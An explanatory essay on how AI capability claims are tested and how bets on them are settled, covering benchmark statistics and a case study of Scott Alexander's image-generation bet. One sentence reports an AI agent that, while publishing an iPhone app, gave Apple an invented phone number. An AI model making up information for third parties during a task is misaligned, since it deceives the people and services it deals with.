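# Checking claims of AI capability progress and settling bets on them

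## What a capability claim says and what a bet adds to it

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a specific task, such as fixing a bug in a program or proving a theorem. Most of these claims today are about large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer requests with text, code or commands to other software. The companies that build the models make capability claims when they release them, as do academics who test the models and users who post striking results online. Hospitals, law firms and governments make decisions that depend on whether the claims are true.

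Testers check a claim by giving the system a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and counting how many it gets right. People who disagree about what AI will be able to do by a given date can also bet on it. Settling the bet requires checking a claim too, because somebody has to decide on the due date whether a system has the capability. That decision depends heavily on how exactly the bettors described the capability.

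### What the word "can" leaves open

Take an invented claim: "this model can translate a legal contract." In conversation nobody would object to it. Two people could still watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether the claim was true, because it leaves all of these open:

- Which system. A company may sell several models under nearly the same name, and one model behaves differently with a dictionary or a longer set of instructions. The system under test is the whole package: exact model version, tools, instructions and computing budget.
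- Which contracts. A two-page lease from Spanish into English is a different job from a 200-page loan agreement from Hungarian into Japanese.
- How many attempts the system had, and whether someone picked out the best one.
- What help it had. A lawyer who corrects a clause halfway through has done part of the work.
- How much time, money and computing it could use.
- Who judges the result: a bilingual lawyer, the company's own staff, another program.
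- By what standard. A reader who wants the gist will accept a draft that a party about to sign would reject.
- By what date, since companies change their models and a claim that was false in March may be true in June.

Published research often leaves the same gaps. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test. Some newer models have a reasoning mode that works through intermediate steps before answering. Only about a fifth of the full-text articles on such models disclose whether it was on. They also found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one then available to the public, by 10.45 points on an index of general capability. That figure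 is less certain because most of the test dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know whether a newer model would have changed any particular result.

### Once, reliably, in general

Even with every blank filled in, "can" may express claims of three different strengths. A one-off claim is that the model has done the task at least once, such as producing one acceptable translation of one contract. A reliability claim is that it succeeds at a stated rate over repeated attempts. A general claim is that the rate holds across the whole kind of task, which here means leases, loans and employment contracts, including ones unlike those in the demonstration.

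One real success proves the one-off claim, but it cannot prove the other two because it may have been a fluke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a stock example from Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Kenny concludes that the player does not have the ability. The entry also cites Alfred Mele, who would allow a weak sense in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, but separates it from the sense that requires control. In much public argument about AI, one side cites a success and the other calls it a fluke, even though they may agree about every fact.

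The entry also gives Romy Jaster's definition of ability, which is close to what a tester needs. In simplified form, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do the thing. The definition leaves open what proportion is high enough and which situations are relevant. A reliability claim has to specify the proportion, and a general claim has to specify both.

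The choice of strength can change the answer by a factor of two. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that the best single run by any model up to October 2025 solved 29% of the 290 problems in the first three tiers. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, solved 46% at least once over 32 runs. Across every run of every model that Epoch AI had on file, 57% were solved at least once. Whether AI could solve more than half of FrontierMath that month therefore depended on whether one counted a single run or all of them together. Some testers use a standard between these two. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five separate runs solve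 it, so one lucky success is not enough.

An average also hides how much success varies from task to task. METR, a research organisation, rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5's figure was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. A model with that profile could translate one lease perfectly on all twenty attempts and fail every time on another.

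Showing that a system is highly reliable takes far more evidence than a demonstration video, which contains one task. METR (2026) notes that tasks where errors are costly and hard to spot are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If a system has never failed and its attempts are independent, it takes 149 successes in a row to make a true rate below 98% implausible by the usual 5% standard, because 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times falls just under 0.05. To measure performance at the 99% level, METR says roughly 300 highly varied tasks are needed in each band of task length.

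### Why a failure counts for less than a success

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to sink it. Failures by AI systems are even harder to interpret, because the tester sets up so much of the situation. If the model breaks off on page 40 of the contract, it may be unable to translate page 41, or it may have hit a length limit that the tester set. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes of a single failed item, such as an unstable output, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misreads a correct answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) adds website checks meant to block bots and limits on how often a program may call a service.

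The software around a model can matter as much as the model. This software, called a harness or scaffold, feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and manages its memory. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% on a set of real software faults with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated how many of the faults the model could repair.

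Budget has a similar effect on some benchmarks. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the cap on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Both gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The runs also let a model submit answers repeatedly, and in half of them it was told whether its last answer was right. On a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark also barely changed. Testers can therefore check whether a model would have succeeded with more computing, and sometimes it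 would not have.

Repeated failure under generous conditions is some evidence that a model cannot do a task. Epoch AI took ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none. These failures still don't rule out a small chance of success on each try. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 709 tries for an even chance of one full solution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies this to dangerous capabilities, where it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a task.

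This asymmetry applies only to one-off claims. Failures do count against a reliability claim. If a system fails on 30 contracts out of 100, it does not translate contracts correctly 98% of the time, at least in that set-up. Successes can also be weak evidence, because the system may have seen the answer beforehand or a person may have helped. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were, and it gave Apple an invented phone number. This is good evidence that an agent can do very nearly the whole job unaided, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a one-off success may be a poor guide to a typical attempt.

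### Capability, score, product, economic effect

People often argue about a capability, a test score, a product or an economic effect using evidence about one of the others. For the contract-translation model, the capability is what it can do with contracts under stated conditions. The test score might be 91 acceptable translations out of 100. The product is a service that a law firm can buy, with its own price and restrictions. The economic effect might be a fall in what firms pay human translators.

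A capability has to be inferred from a score. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what being capable at the task means, usually without stating it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not mean that the system has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how well the scoring rules of the widely used benchmarks it examines track that capability.

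The tested system can also differ from the product that customers use. The cyber-security data that McFadyen and colleagues used included a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had supplied to the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation. It was the newer of two versions the institute tested, so the name referred to two systems even within the institute's tests. A firm that buys a product learns about its own use of it, which is a separate question. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a developer's score on questions with the text supplied and a firm's own study of memos that staff review afterwards. Both results can be sound without either supporting the other. The firm's study may justify using the system for one type of request, with review, without establishing what the underlying model can do.

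Economic effects are the furthest removed from what a test measures. METR points out that doubling the length of task a model can handle does not double the amount of work it automates, because the remaining failures may take more human labour to repair. Estimating the labour saved would require measuring the time people spend writing requests, waiting, and checking and correcting the output. The claim that AI "can" translate contracts is therefore compatible with translators still being busy.

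### The parts of a bet

To bet, two people must say which of these things they disagree about. A bet has a proposition that will turn out true or false, a deadline, stakes (what each side loses if it is wrong), and a resolver. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that decides the outcome by applying written conditions, called the resolution criteria. Some propositions take little work to specify. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* describes Warren Buffett's $1 million wager with a hedge fund operator on whether the operator's investments would beat the S&P 500 share index over ten years, after fees.

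The claim that AI "can translate a legal contract" needs more detail before anyone can bet on it. The bettors might bet on whether, by 31 December 2027, a system on public sale will translate at least 19 of 20 unpublished commercial leases from Spanish into English, with one attempt each and no human help, to a standard that two named bilingual lawyers accept. The claim is now about reliability on a narrow kind of contract. It may also be a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for what the bettors really disagree about, perhaps the future of translators.

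The Long Now Foundation opened a site for such bets, called Long Bets, in 2002. As Wired described the idea that May, a sceptic answers a grand claim with "Would you bet on that?", and the terms stay public. The site's rules, according to Business Insider, include a minimum period of two years, a written argument and at least $200 from each side. Most bets between acquaintances, like the 2022 wager on image generation, need fewer formalities. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk recommends simply confirming the terms by email when the parties trust each other, and using a joint account for larger sums or less trust, though this locks the money up.

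A question on a forecasting platform has a proposition, a deadline and a resolver, but no opponent, and participants do not have to stake money. Each participant states a probability, which the platform scores once the outcome is known. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the forecaster's error, so a forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

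In a prediction market, many traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the proposition comes true. A price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 60%, and it changes as news arrives. Traders can sell early, while bettors usually have to wait for the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* observes that this helps only if information arrives gradually, so a market is a poor fit for a question on which nearly all the news comes just before the deadline. Markets need resolution criteria as much as bets do. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* excludes scores based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so Epoch AI's 57% would not have counted.

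The stakes also show something about how confident each side is. A bettor breaks even on average when the chance of winning, multiplied by the gain, equals the chance of losing, multiplied by the loss. Rearranged, that gives:

break-even probability = amount risked / (amount risked + amount to be won)

Suppose Ana risks $200 to win $100 from Ben that the lease translations will succeed. Her break-even probability is 200 / 300, or about 67%. If both care only about the money, Ana thinks the probability of success is higher than that and Ben thinks it is lower. We can't tell from the bet whether Ana's estimate is 70% or 99%.

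In a long bet, the stake could have earned a return elsewhere, which raises the probability a bettor needs to break even. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk (2019) asks how sure one must be before a Long Bet sends more to one's favoured charity than setting the money aside for charity now. The stakes are equal, so the formula alone gives 50%. But the winner's charity receives both stakes plus only half the investment income. If each side stakes $200 and investments double over the life of the bet, the winning charity gets $600, while $200 in a charitable fund would have grown to $400. The break-even probability is then 400 / 600, again about 67%, so a bettor who is 60% sure would do more for the charity by putting the money in the fund.

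## A bet followed from start to finish: image generation, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would be able to follow a certain kind of instruction within three years. An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI had just released one called DALL-E 2. When Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but mixed up which colour belonged to which shape and where each shape went. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, roughly the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts.

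Alexander had written that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of these mistakes, and he expected them to go away within months. Vitor thought this was naive. He thought the failures showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and he called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. He offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to test the disagreement.

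### The terms

Alexander proposed the terms, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives in full. On 1 June 2025 the two would give five prompts to the best image model of the day. Slightly reworded, they were:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
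3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. Alexander could choose which model counted as the best, and he promised to announce the result on his blog. If the two disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, would judge.

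These terms set a strict standard for each picture but require few pictures to meet it. Three good images out of fifty could be enough, a success rate of 6%, as a reader later pointed out in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. Vitor noticed the problem soon after agreeing. In a comment on the blog of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, he wrote that counting only the best sample made the task too easy, but that he wouldn't try to pull out over it.

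### The verdicts

Over the next three years, people judged the images that several models made from the prompts. Alexander made some of the judgements himself, and paid raters at Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, made others.

| Date | Model | Judged by | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 |
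| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| 2022, same images | Imagen | Surge's raters | no | yes | evenly split | no | no | 1/5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge's raters | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge's raters | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2/5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, then Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 |

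Long before the deadline, Alexander asked readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 230* for access to Parti, a new Google model, to check whether he had already won. By September 2022 researchers, employees and beta testers had helped him run the prompts on several newer models. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Google's Imagen got three of the five prompts right, Parti two and Stable Diffusion none. Parti got a third prompt right in its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander concluded that a model able to win had probably existed before he made the bet.

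Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He then counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. The basketball picture, the weakest of the three, showed a robot in a little hat, which he called "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". He argued that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw, so the picture should be judged with some leniency. Without that leniency, he would have had only two correct prompts out of five, too few to win the bet.

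### What Surge AI's raters did

Many of Alexander's readers thought he had declared victory too soon. Edwin Chen of Surge AI offered to have the company's raters look at the Imagen pictures. Surge had a commercial reason to get involved, since it described human evaluation of AI models as one of its flagship applications and the public dispute was good advertising for that service. It had less obvious reason to favour either bettor. In its post, Surge said that future models would soon get all five prompts right, and offered to raise the stakes if Alexander wanted to resume the bet.

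First, the raters guessed the prompts from the images alone. In the guesses that Surge AI published, nobody looking at the astronaut picture mentioned lipstick. Raters described the llama's bell as around its neck or on its snout, never on its tail. They described the basketball as orange and hovering above the robot's hand, and mentioned neither a farmer nor a cathedral.

This method catches errors that someone who already knows the prompt might overlook. The Surge post's writer admits missing that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand rather than being held. But the method can also be too harsh, because people don't list everything they see. None of the published guesses for the cat picture mentioned a factory, yet the picture became Imagen's one clear success once raters knew what to look for. Surge said the guessing was "just for fun" and did not measure the model's performance.

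Ten raters then saw the prompts and images together and judged whether each image was accurate. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted two others. They split five to five on the best llama picture. Some of the doubters thought the object on the llama's rear was a globe, and others weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot. No rater thought any robot looked like a farmer. Nobody saw lipstick on the fox, though Surge acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper copies of the images. Alexander would still have been one prompt short even if the tie over the llama had gone his way.

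Finally, twenty raters compared Imagen's and DALL-E's pictures for the same prompts on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, the fox and the farmer. Their preference for Imagen on the cat was slight, partly because the prompt was unclear about whether the robot or the cat should wear the hat. Alexander had given Imagen 3/5 and DALL-E 0/5. A comparison can't show whether either model met the bet's standard, but the raters did not see a gap that large, and they slightly preferred DALL-E on one of the three prompts he had awarded to Imagen.

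Alexander accepted the score of 1/5 and agreed to wait until June 2025.

### Near misses, and a forecast that failed

Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 included a question on whether any model would win the bet by the end of that year. The question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), made the outcome depend on "Edwin Chen's satisfaction".

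Chen (2024) reported the result on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Surge had generated ten images per prompt with each model, as the bet required, and five raters judged them. None of Midjourney's fifty images passed. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images passed, but none of its others did. In most of the other farmer images, the basketball looked more orange than red.

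DALL-E 3 came very close to getting the fox prompt right. Surge AI picked the two images it thought most likely to cause an argument, showed them to professional prompt writers who had not seen this prompt, and quotes some of their descriptions. In one picture, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but one person thought the fox had a cherry in its mouth and another thought it was sticking out its tongue. A slightly looser reading of "holding" would have given Alexander a third prompt and settled the question the other way.

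So the question resolved No, and most forecasters had expected Yes. Metaculus shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. Alexander gives 62% for prediction markets, but he doesn't name them or date the price. The two figures are compatible because they come from different crowds and perhaps from different times. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 90% and 0.38 for one of 62%. A single miss doesn't show that a group forecasts badly, since one in ten of its 90% forecasts should fail. But forecasters had to predict both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be. They had some evidence of his strictness, because his raters had rejected two of Alexander's three claimed successes in 2022.

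In late 2024 the bet may have reached its threshold, but no one settled it. A reader said a version of Imagen had passed in September, but he or she had not posted the pictures and could not remember all the details. Another set of pictures, from Imagen 3, appeared in December, and Alexander scored it 3/5. The llama finally had a bell on its tail, but the raven picture was not in stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. Alexander tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no reply, and let the bet run until its end date.

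On 1 June 2025 a reader helped Alexander run the prompts on ChatGPT 4o. Alexander counted all five as correct, each on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had clearly won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, however, one reader said the lines in the stained glass did not join up as they would in a real window, another saw nothing in the cat picture that marked the room as a factory, and a third thought the ball was plainly orange. Even if two of these objections are right, Alexander still has the three correct prompts he needed to win, and nine unused tries on each of the other two.

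### Checking the case against its terms

The terms describe one test, on one date, with the best model then available, and don't provide for an early win. Alexander treated any earlier success as enough, which gave him extra chances to win without adding any risk of losing, because a failed test in 2022 or 2024 left the bet open, while a successful one would have ended it. A skill that models have in 2022 will almost certainly still exist in 2025, which is a sensible reason for the losing side to concede early. But Vitor had not conceded, and Alexander did not ask him before announcing victory. Vitor later wrote that he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. He felt too much social pressure to object strongly, and he said that Alexander apologised to several well-known people afterwards but never to him.

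The two also disagree about whether they both accepted robots as stand-ins for humans. Alexander wrote in 2025 that "we agreed" to it, and Vitor replied that Alexander had decided it alone. Alexander's post from September 2022 fits Vitor's account better. In it, he presented the robots as a way around Imagen's restrictions, said the requirement was not in the original bet, and mentioned no agreement. The substitution mattered in 2022, when the third success depended on how much a robot looked like a farmer. By January 2024 DALL-E 3 could draw people, so robots were no longer needed.

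Gwern was the named judge, but Chen acted as judge for more than two years. Under the terms, Gwern decides only if Alexander and Vitor disagree. In 2022 most of the protest came from readers other than Vitor, Surge volunteered, and Alexander accepted the result. The forecasting question was then set to resolve on Chen's opinion, and by December 2024 Alexander was waiting for a ruling from Chen, whom the bet does not mention. Alexander could have asked Vitor whether he accepted 3/5, and gone to Gwern if Vitor didn't.

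The new judge also applied a different standard. Surge had used groups of raters and counted orange basketballs against the models in both of its evaluations, while Gwern judged alone and allowed for the lighting's effect on the ball's color. Surge's raters might have scored the 2025 images below 5/5, but they would have had to reject three of them to change who won the bet.

Some smaller details differ between accounts:

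- **The stake.** Surge's 2022 post says Alexander stood to win $3,000 and gives no source. The terms say $100, and Alexander's last post asks Vitor for $100, so that was the stake.
- **The number of tries.** Replying to a reader in 2025, Alexander said the limit was five attempts per prompt. The written terms say ten. It made no difference, because 4o needed only one.
- **The model.** Alexander calls it "ChatGPT 4o" and gives a month of release, but no version number or settings. One reader who repeated some tests on the free version of ChatGPT admitted to not knowing whether it was the same model. We know which product won the bet, but not the exact system under test.

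### The argument over what the win meant

Vitor accepted that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and pointed out that he would have won with a two-year deadline. That fits the verdicts, since Surge's raters gave no model more than 2/5 before June 2024 and Alexander had given up his own 3/5 for Imagen. Vitor also thought he had agreed to prompts that were too easy, and he still considered compositionality one of the main weaknesses of current AI. As an example outside image generation, he described asking Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a program. Claude explained each change clearly, then returned a program that was about half as long as the original and did not run.

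Alexander drew a much larger conclusion, from an argument he set out when he made the bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he describes a cycle in which critics, often Marcus, find simple tasks that a new AI fails and say that these tasks need real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same general kind does them, and the critics find slightly harder tasks and repeat the claim. He had tested this on OpenAI's language models. Marcus had published nine prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, and an advanced version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander gave the same version 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts of his own, to make sure that OpenAI had not added the right answers to Marcus's.

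The bet gave him another example for the argument he was making by 2025, that pattern-matching and understanding are not fundamentally different. He said we call pattern-matching "understanding" once it goes as deep as humans can go. On this view, AI's current failures are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

The cycle did occur in the cases he cites, but it does not establish the conclusion, as Alexander acknowledged in 2022. His example was ELIZA, an old and very simple chatbot. If a user says hello in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA greets them as though they had just arrived. A programmer could fix that, and the chatbot would still have nothing like human intelligence. So critics can still be right about what a system lacks even as it overcomes one failure after another.

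His prediction of how the progress would happen was also less accurate than the bet itself. In 2022 he guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, that could solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 scored 2/5. Several of his readers attributed 4o's improvement to a different design, in which one model handles both text and images and builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. They were partly guessing about how 4o works. If they are right, the win is weaker support for the view that size alone is enough. The bet's terms didn't cover how a model succeeded, so we can't tell from the result which explanation is correct.

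In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won the bet but accuses him of a motte and bailey, which here means showing that models can now draw these scenes and then acting as though he had shown that they have mastered compositionality. The charge has some basis, because Alexander's 2025 post begins by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", while his 2022 post had expressly declined to claim that for Imagen.

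Marcus himself argues that compositionality is a general ability, so a handful of prompts can only sample it. These five had also been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, or a developer who knew about these weaknesses could have created extra examples to fix them. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of success on other prompts. Marcus then tried other prompts on 4o, including one that asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. 4o got it wrong in all four attempts. In the first, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

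A few weeks earlier Marcus, in *Image generation*, had tested Google's Imagen 4 and found similar problems. It failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and it struggled to draw a watch showing any time other than ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements. He distinguishes between getting a particular picture out of a system with some effort and relying on the system to interpret any given prompt. The bet allowed ten tries per prompt, so it mostly tested whether someone could get a particular picture. 4o did better than the terms required by getting all five right on the first try, but five images are still very little evidence for a general claim.

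Memorisation probably doesn't explain the win, however. When a reader raised the same worry, Alexander ran that reader's new prompt, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and the reader found the picture convincing. Marcus reports that 4o also drew his scientist in a nightclub, holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Those prompts were new and about as hard as the ones in the bet. The stage scene was also new but much harder, with five figures and something odd about each, so 4o could have failed because the prompt was unfamiliar or because it was complicated. The few successes on new, simple prompts suggest that complexity is the main problem, but many more tests would be needed to be confident.

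Alexander and Marcus mostly agree on the facts. Alexander gave 4o a harder prompt of his own, which asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He reports that 4o failed, and compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and carry on, though he admits he can't prove it. Marcus thinks the failures come from limitations built into large language models.

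Alexander also complains that the critics keep changing their standard. Marcus can answer that he wrote in June 2022 that the specific prompts didn't matter, only whether the general kind of failure persisted. I think that clears him of changing his position after the bet. But it means Alexander can't win the argument, because however many prompts a model gets right, someone can always look for another that it gets wrong.

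In less than an hour, Marcus had found half a dozen failures that a teenager could spot. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he invited Alexander to bet on it. He did not specify in the invitation how complicated a prompt could be, how many attempts the model would get, how long the search could take, or who would judge.

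## Fixed evaluation sets: size, errors and revisions

Anyone who chooses examples after seeing the output can make a system look better or worse than it is. Marcus could keep trying prompts until 4o failed, and an admirer of 4o could do the same until it succeeded. To prevent this, a tester using an evaluation set fixes the items and the scoring rule first, runs the system on every item, and reports the result for the whole set.

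The rule also has to cover technical failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 48 unpublished problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Google's service kept returning errors on three of them, even after at least ten retries, so Epoch AI marked them wrong. Gemini scored 19%, or nine problems. It would have scored 20% if Epoch AI had left the three out, and up to 25% if they had run properly. Marking such problems wrong and leaving them out are both reasonable, but a tester who chooses between the two after seeing the scores can favour a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, recommend choosing the rule for missing results before the run and publishing the number of missing results next to the score.

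### Who can check a score

Anyone can download a public set and repeat the test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did this with the 731 public programming tasks of SWE-bench Pro, running every model in the same harness instead of the one each developer preferred (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Sometimes outsiders don't need to run the models. The organisers of SWE-bench, an older set of programming tasks, publish which problems each system solved, and Liu and colleagues used those records to re-examine 254 entries. But developers can download a public set too, and the answers can end up in a model's training data.

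A held-out set avoids this because neither the developer nor the public has the items. But only the organisation that holds them can repeat the test, so everyone else has to trust it. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems with logs of models attempting them. Outsiders can use these to see how the test works, but not to check a score on the private problems.

The organiser of a semi-private set doesn't publish the items, but some outsiders see them. This can happen because the model runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send the questions there. As a precaution, Epoch AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another hosting company, Fireworks, "for data security". The organiser can check a score on a semi-private set, and so can anyone it gives access to.

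An item can also be held out from one company's models but not from another's. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so those problems are not held out from OpenAI's models, though they may be from Google's.

Restricted access also makes it harder to tell why two scores differ. OpenAI tested its o3 model on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement and got different results from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI says OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used. Someone without access to the problems and the runs can't tell which of these explains the difference.

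### How much of a score is luck

A system that gets 80% on one set of questions might get 75% or 85% on another set of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. If a system gets a share p of n independent items right, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score of 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, on 30 items and about 2 points on 500. Roughly 95% of the time, a score will fall within two standard errors of the rate the system would achieve on an endless supply of similar items. So 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 66% to 94%, and 400 out of 500 with a true rate of about 76% to 84%.

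Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. Readers should check whether a margin is a standard error or a 95% range. Epoch AI gives Gemini's score as 19% ±6%, where 6% is one standard error, so the 95% range is about ±12%.

The formula understates uncertainty for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 items, the formula's 95% ranges contained that rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets all or none of the items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. It gives a range of 89% to 100% for a score of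 30 out of 30, and 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30.

A bet on a threshold can be settled wrongly if the test is small. Suppose Ana bets Ben that a model will score at least 80%, but its true rate is 75%, so Ana should lose. She wins about 35% of the time on a 30-item test and less than 1% of the time on a 500-item test. More items don't help when the true rate equals the threshold. A model with a true rate of 80% passes the 500-item test slightly more than half the time.

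The lease bet from earlier, which required 19 acceptable translations out of 20, has the same weakness. A system that gets 90% of leases right would win it 39% of the time, and one that gets 98% right would still lose about 6% of the time. To find out whether the system reaches 95%, Ana and Ben would need to test it on far more than 20 leases.

### Luck on the same questions

There is a complication for bets on a named test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a score varies both because of which questions the tester chose and because of how the model happened to answer them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

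total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

The variance of a benchmark score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts. One comes from the choice of problems and the other from variation between runs. Someone who wants to know how good a model is at programming needs to allow for both. For a bet on the score on 500 specific problems, only the variation between runs matters, because how the model would do on other problems doesn't affect the outcome.

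Variation between runs can be enough to decide a bet. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. They used two harnesses and two settings for each model, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination averaged 23.9%, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%, so the outcome of a bet on whether it would reach 25% could have depended on which run somebody published.

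A tester might try to remove the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of each word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at a temperature of zero, where the model should in theory always give the same answer. The change also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it can change what the test measures.

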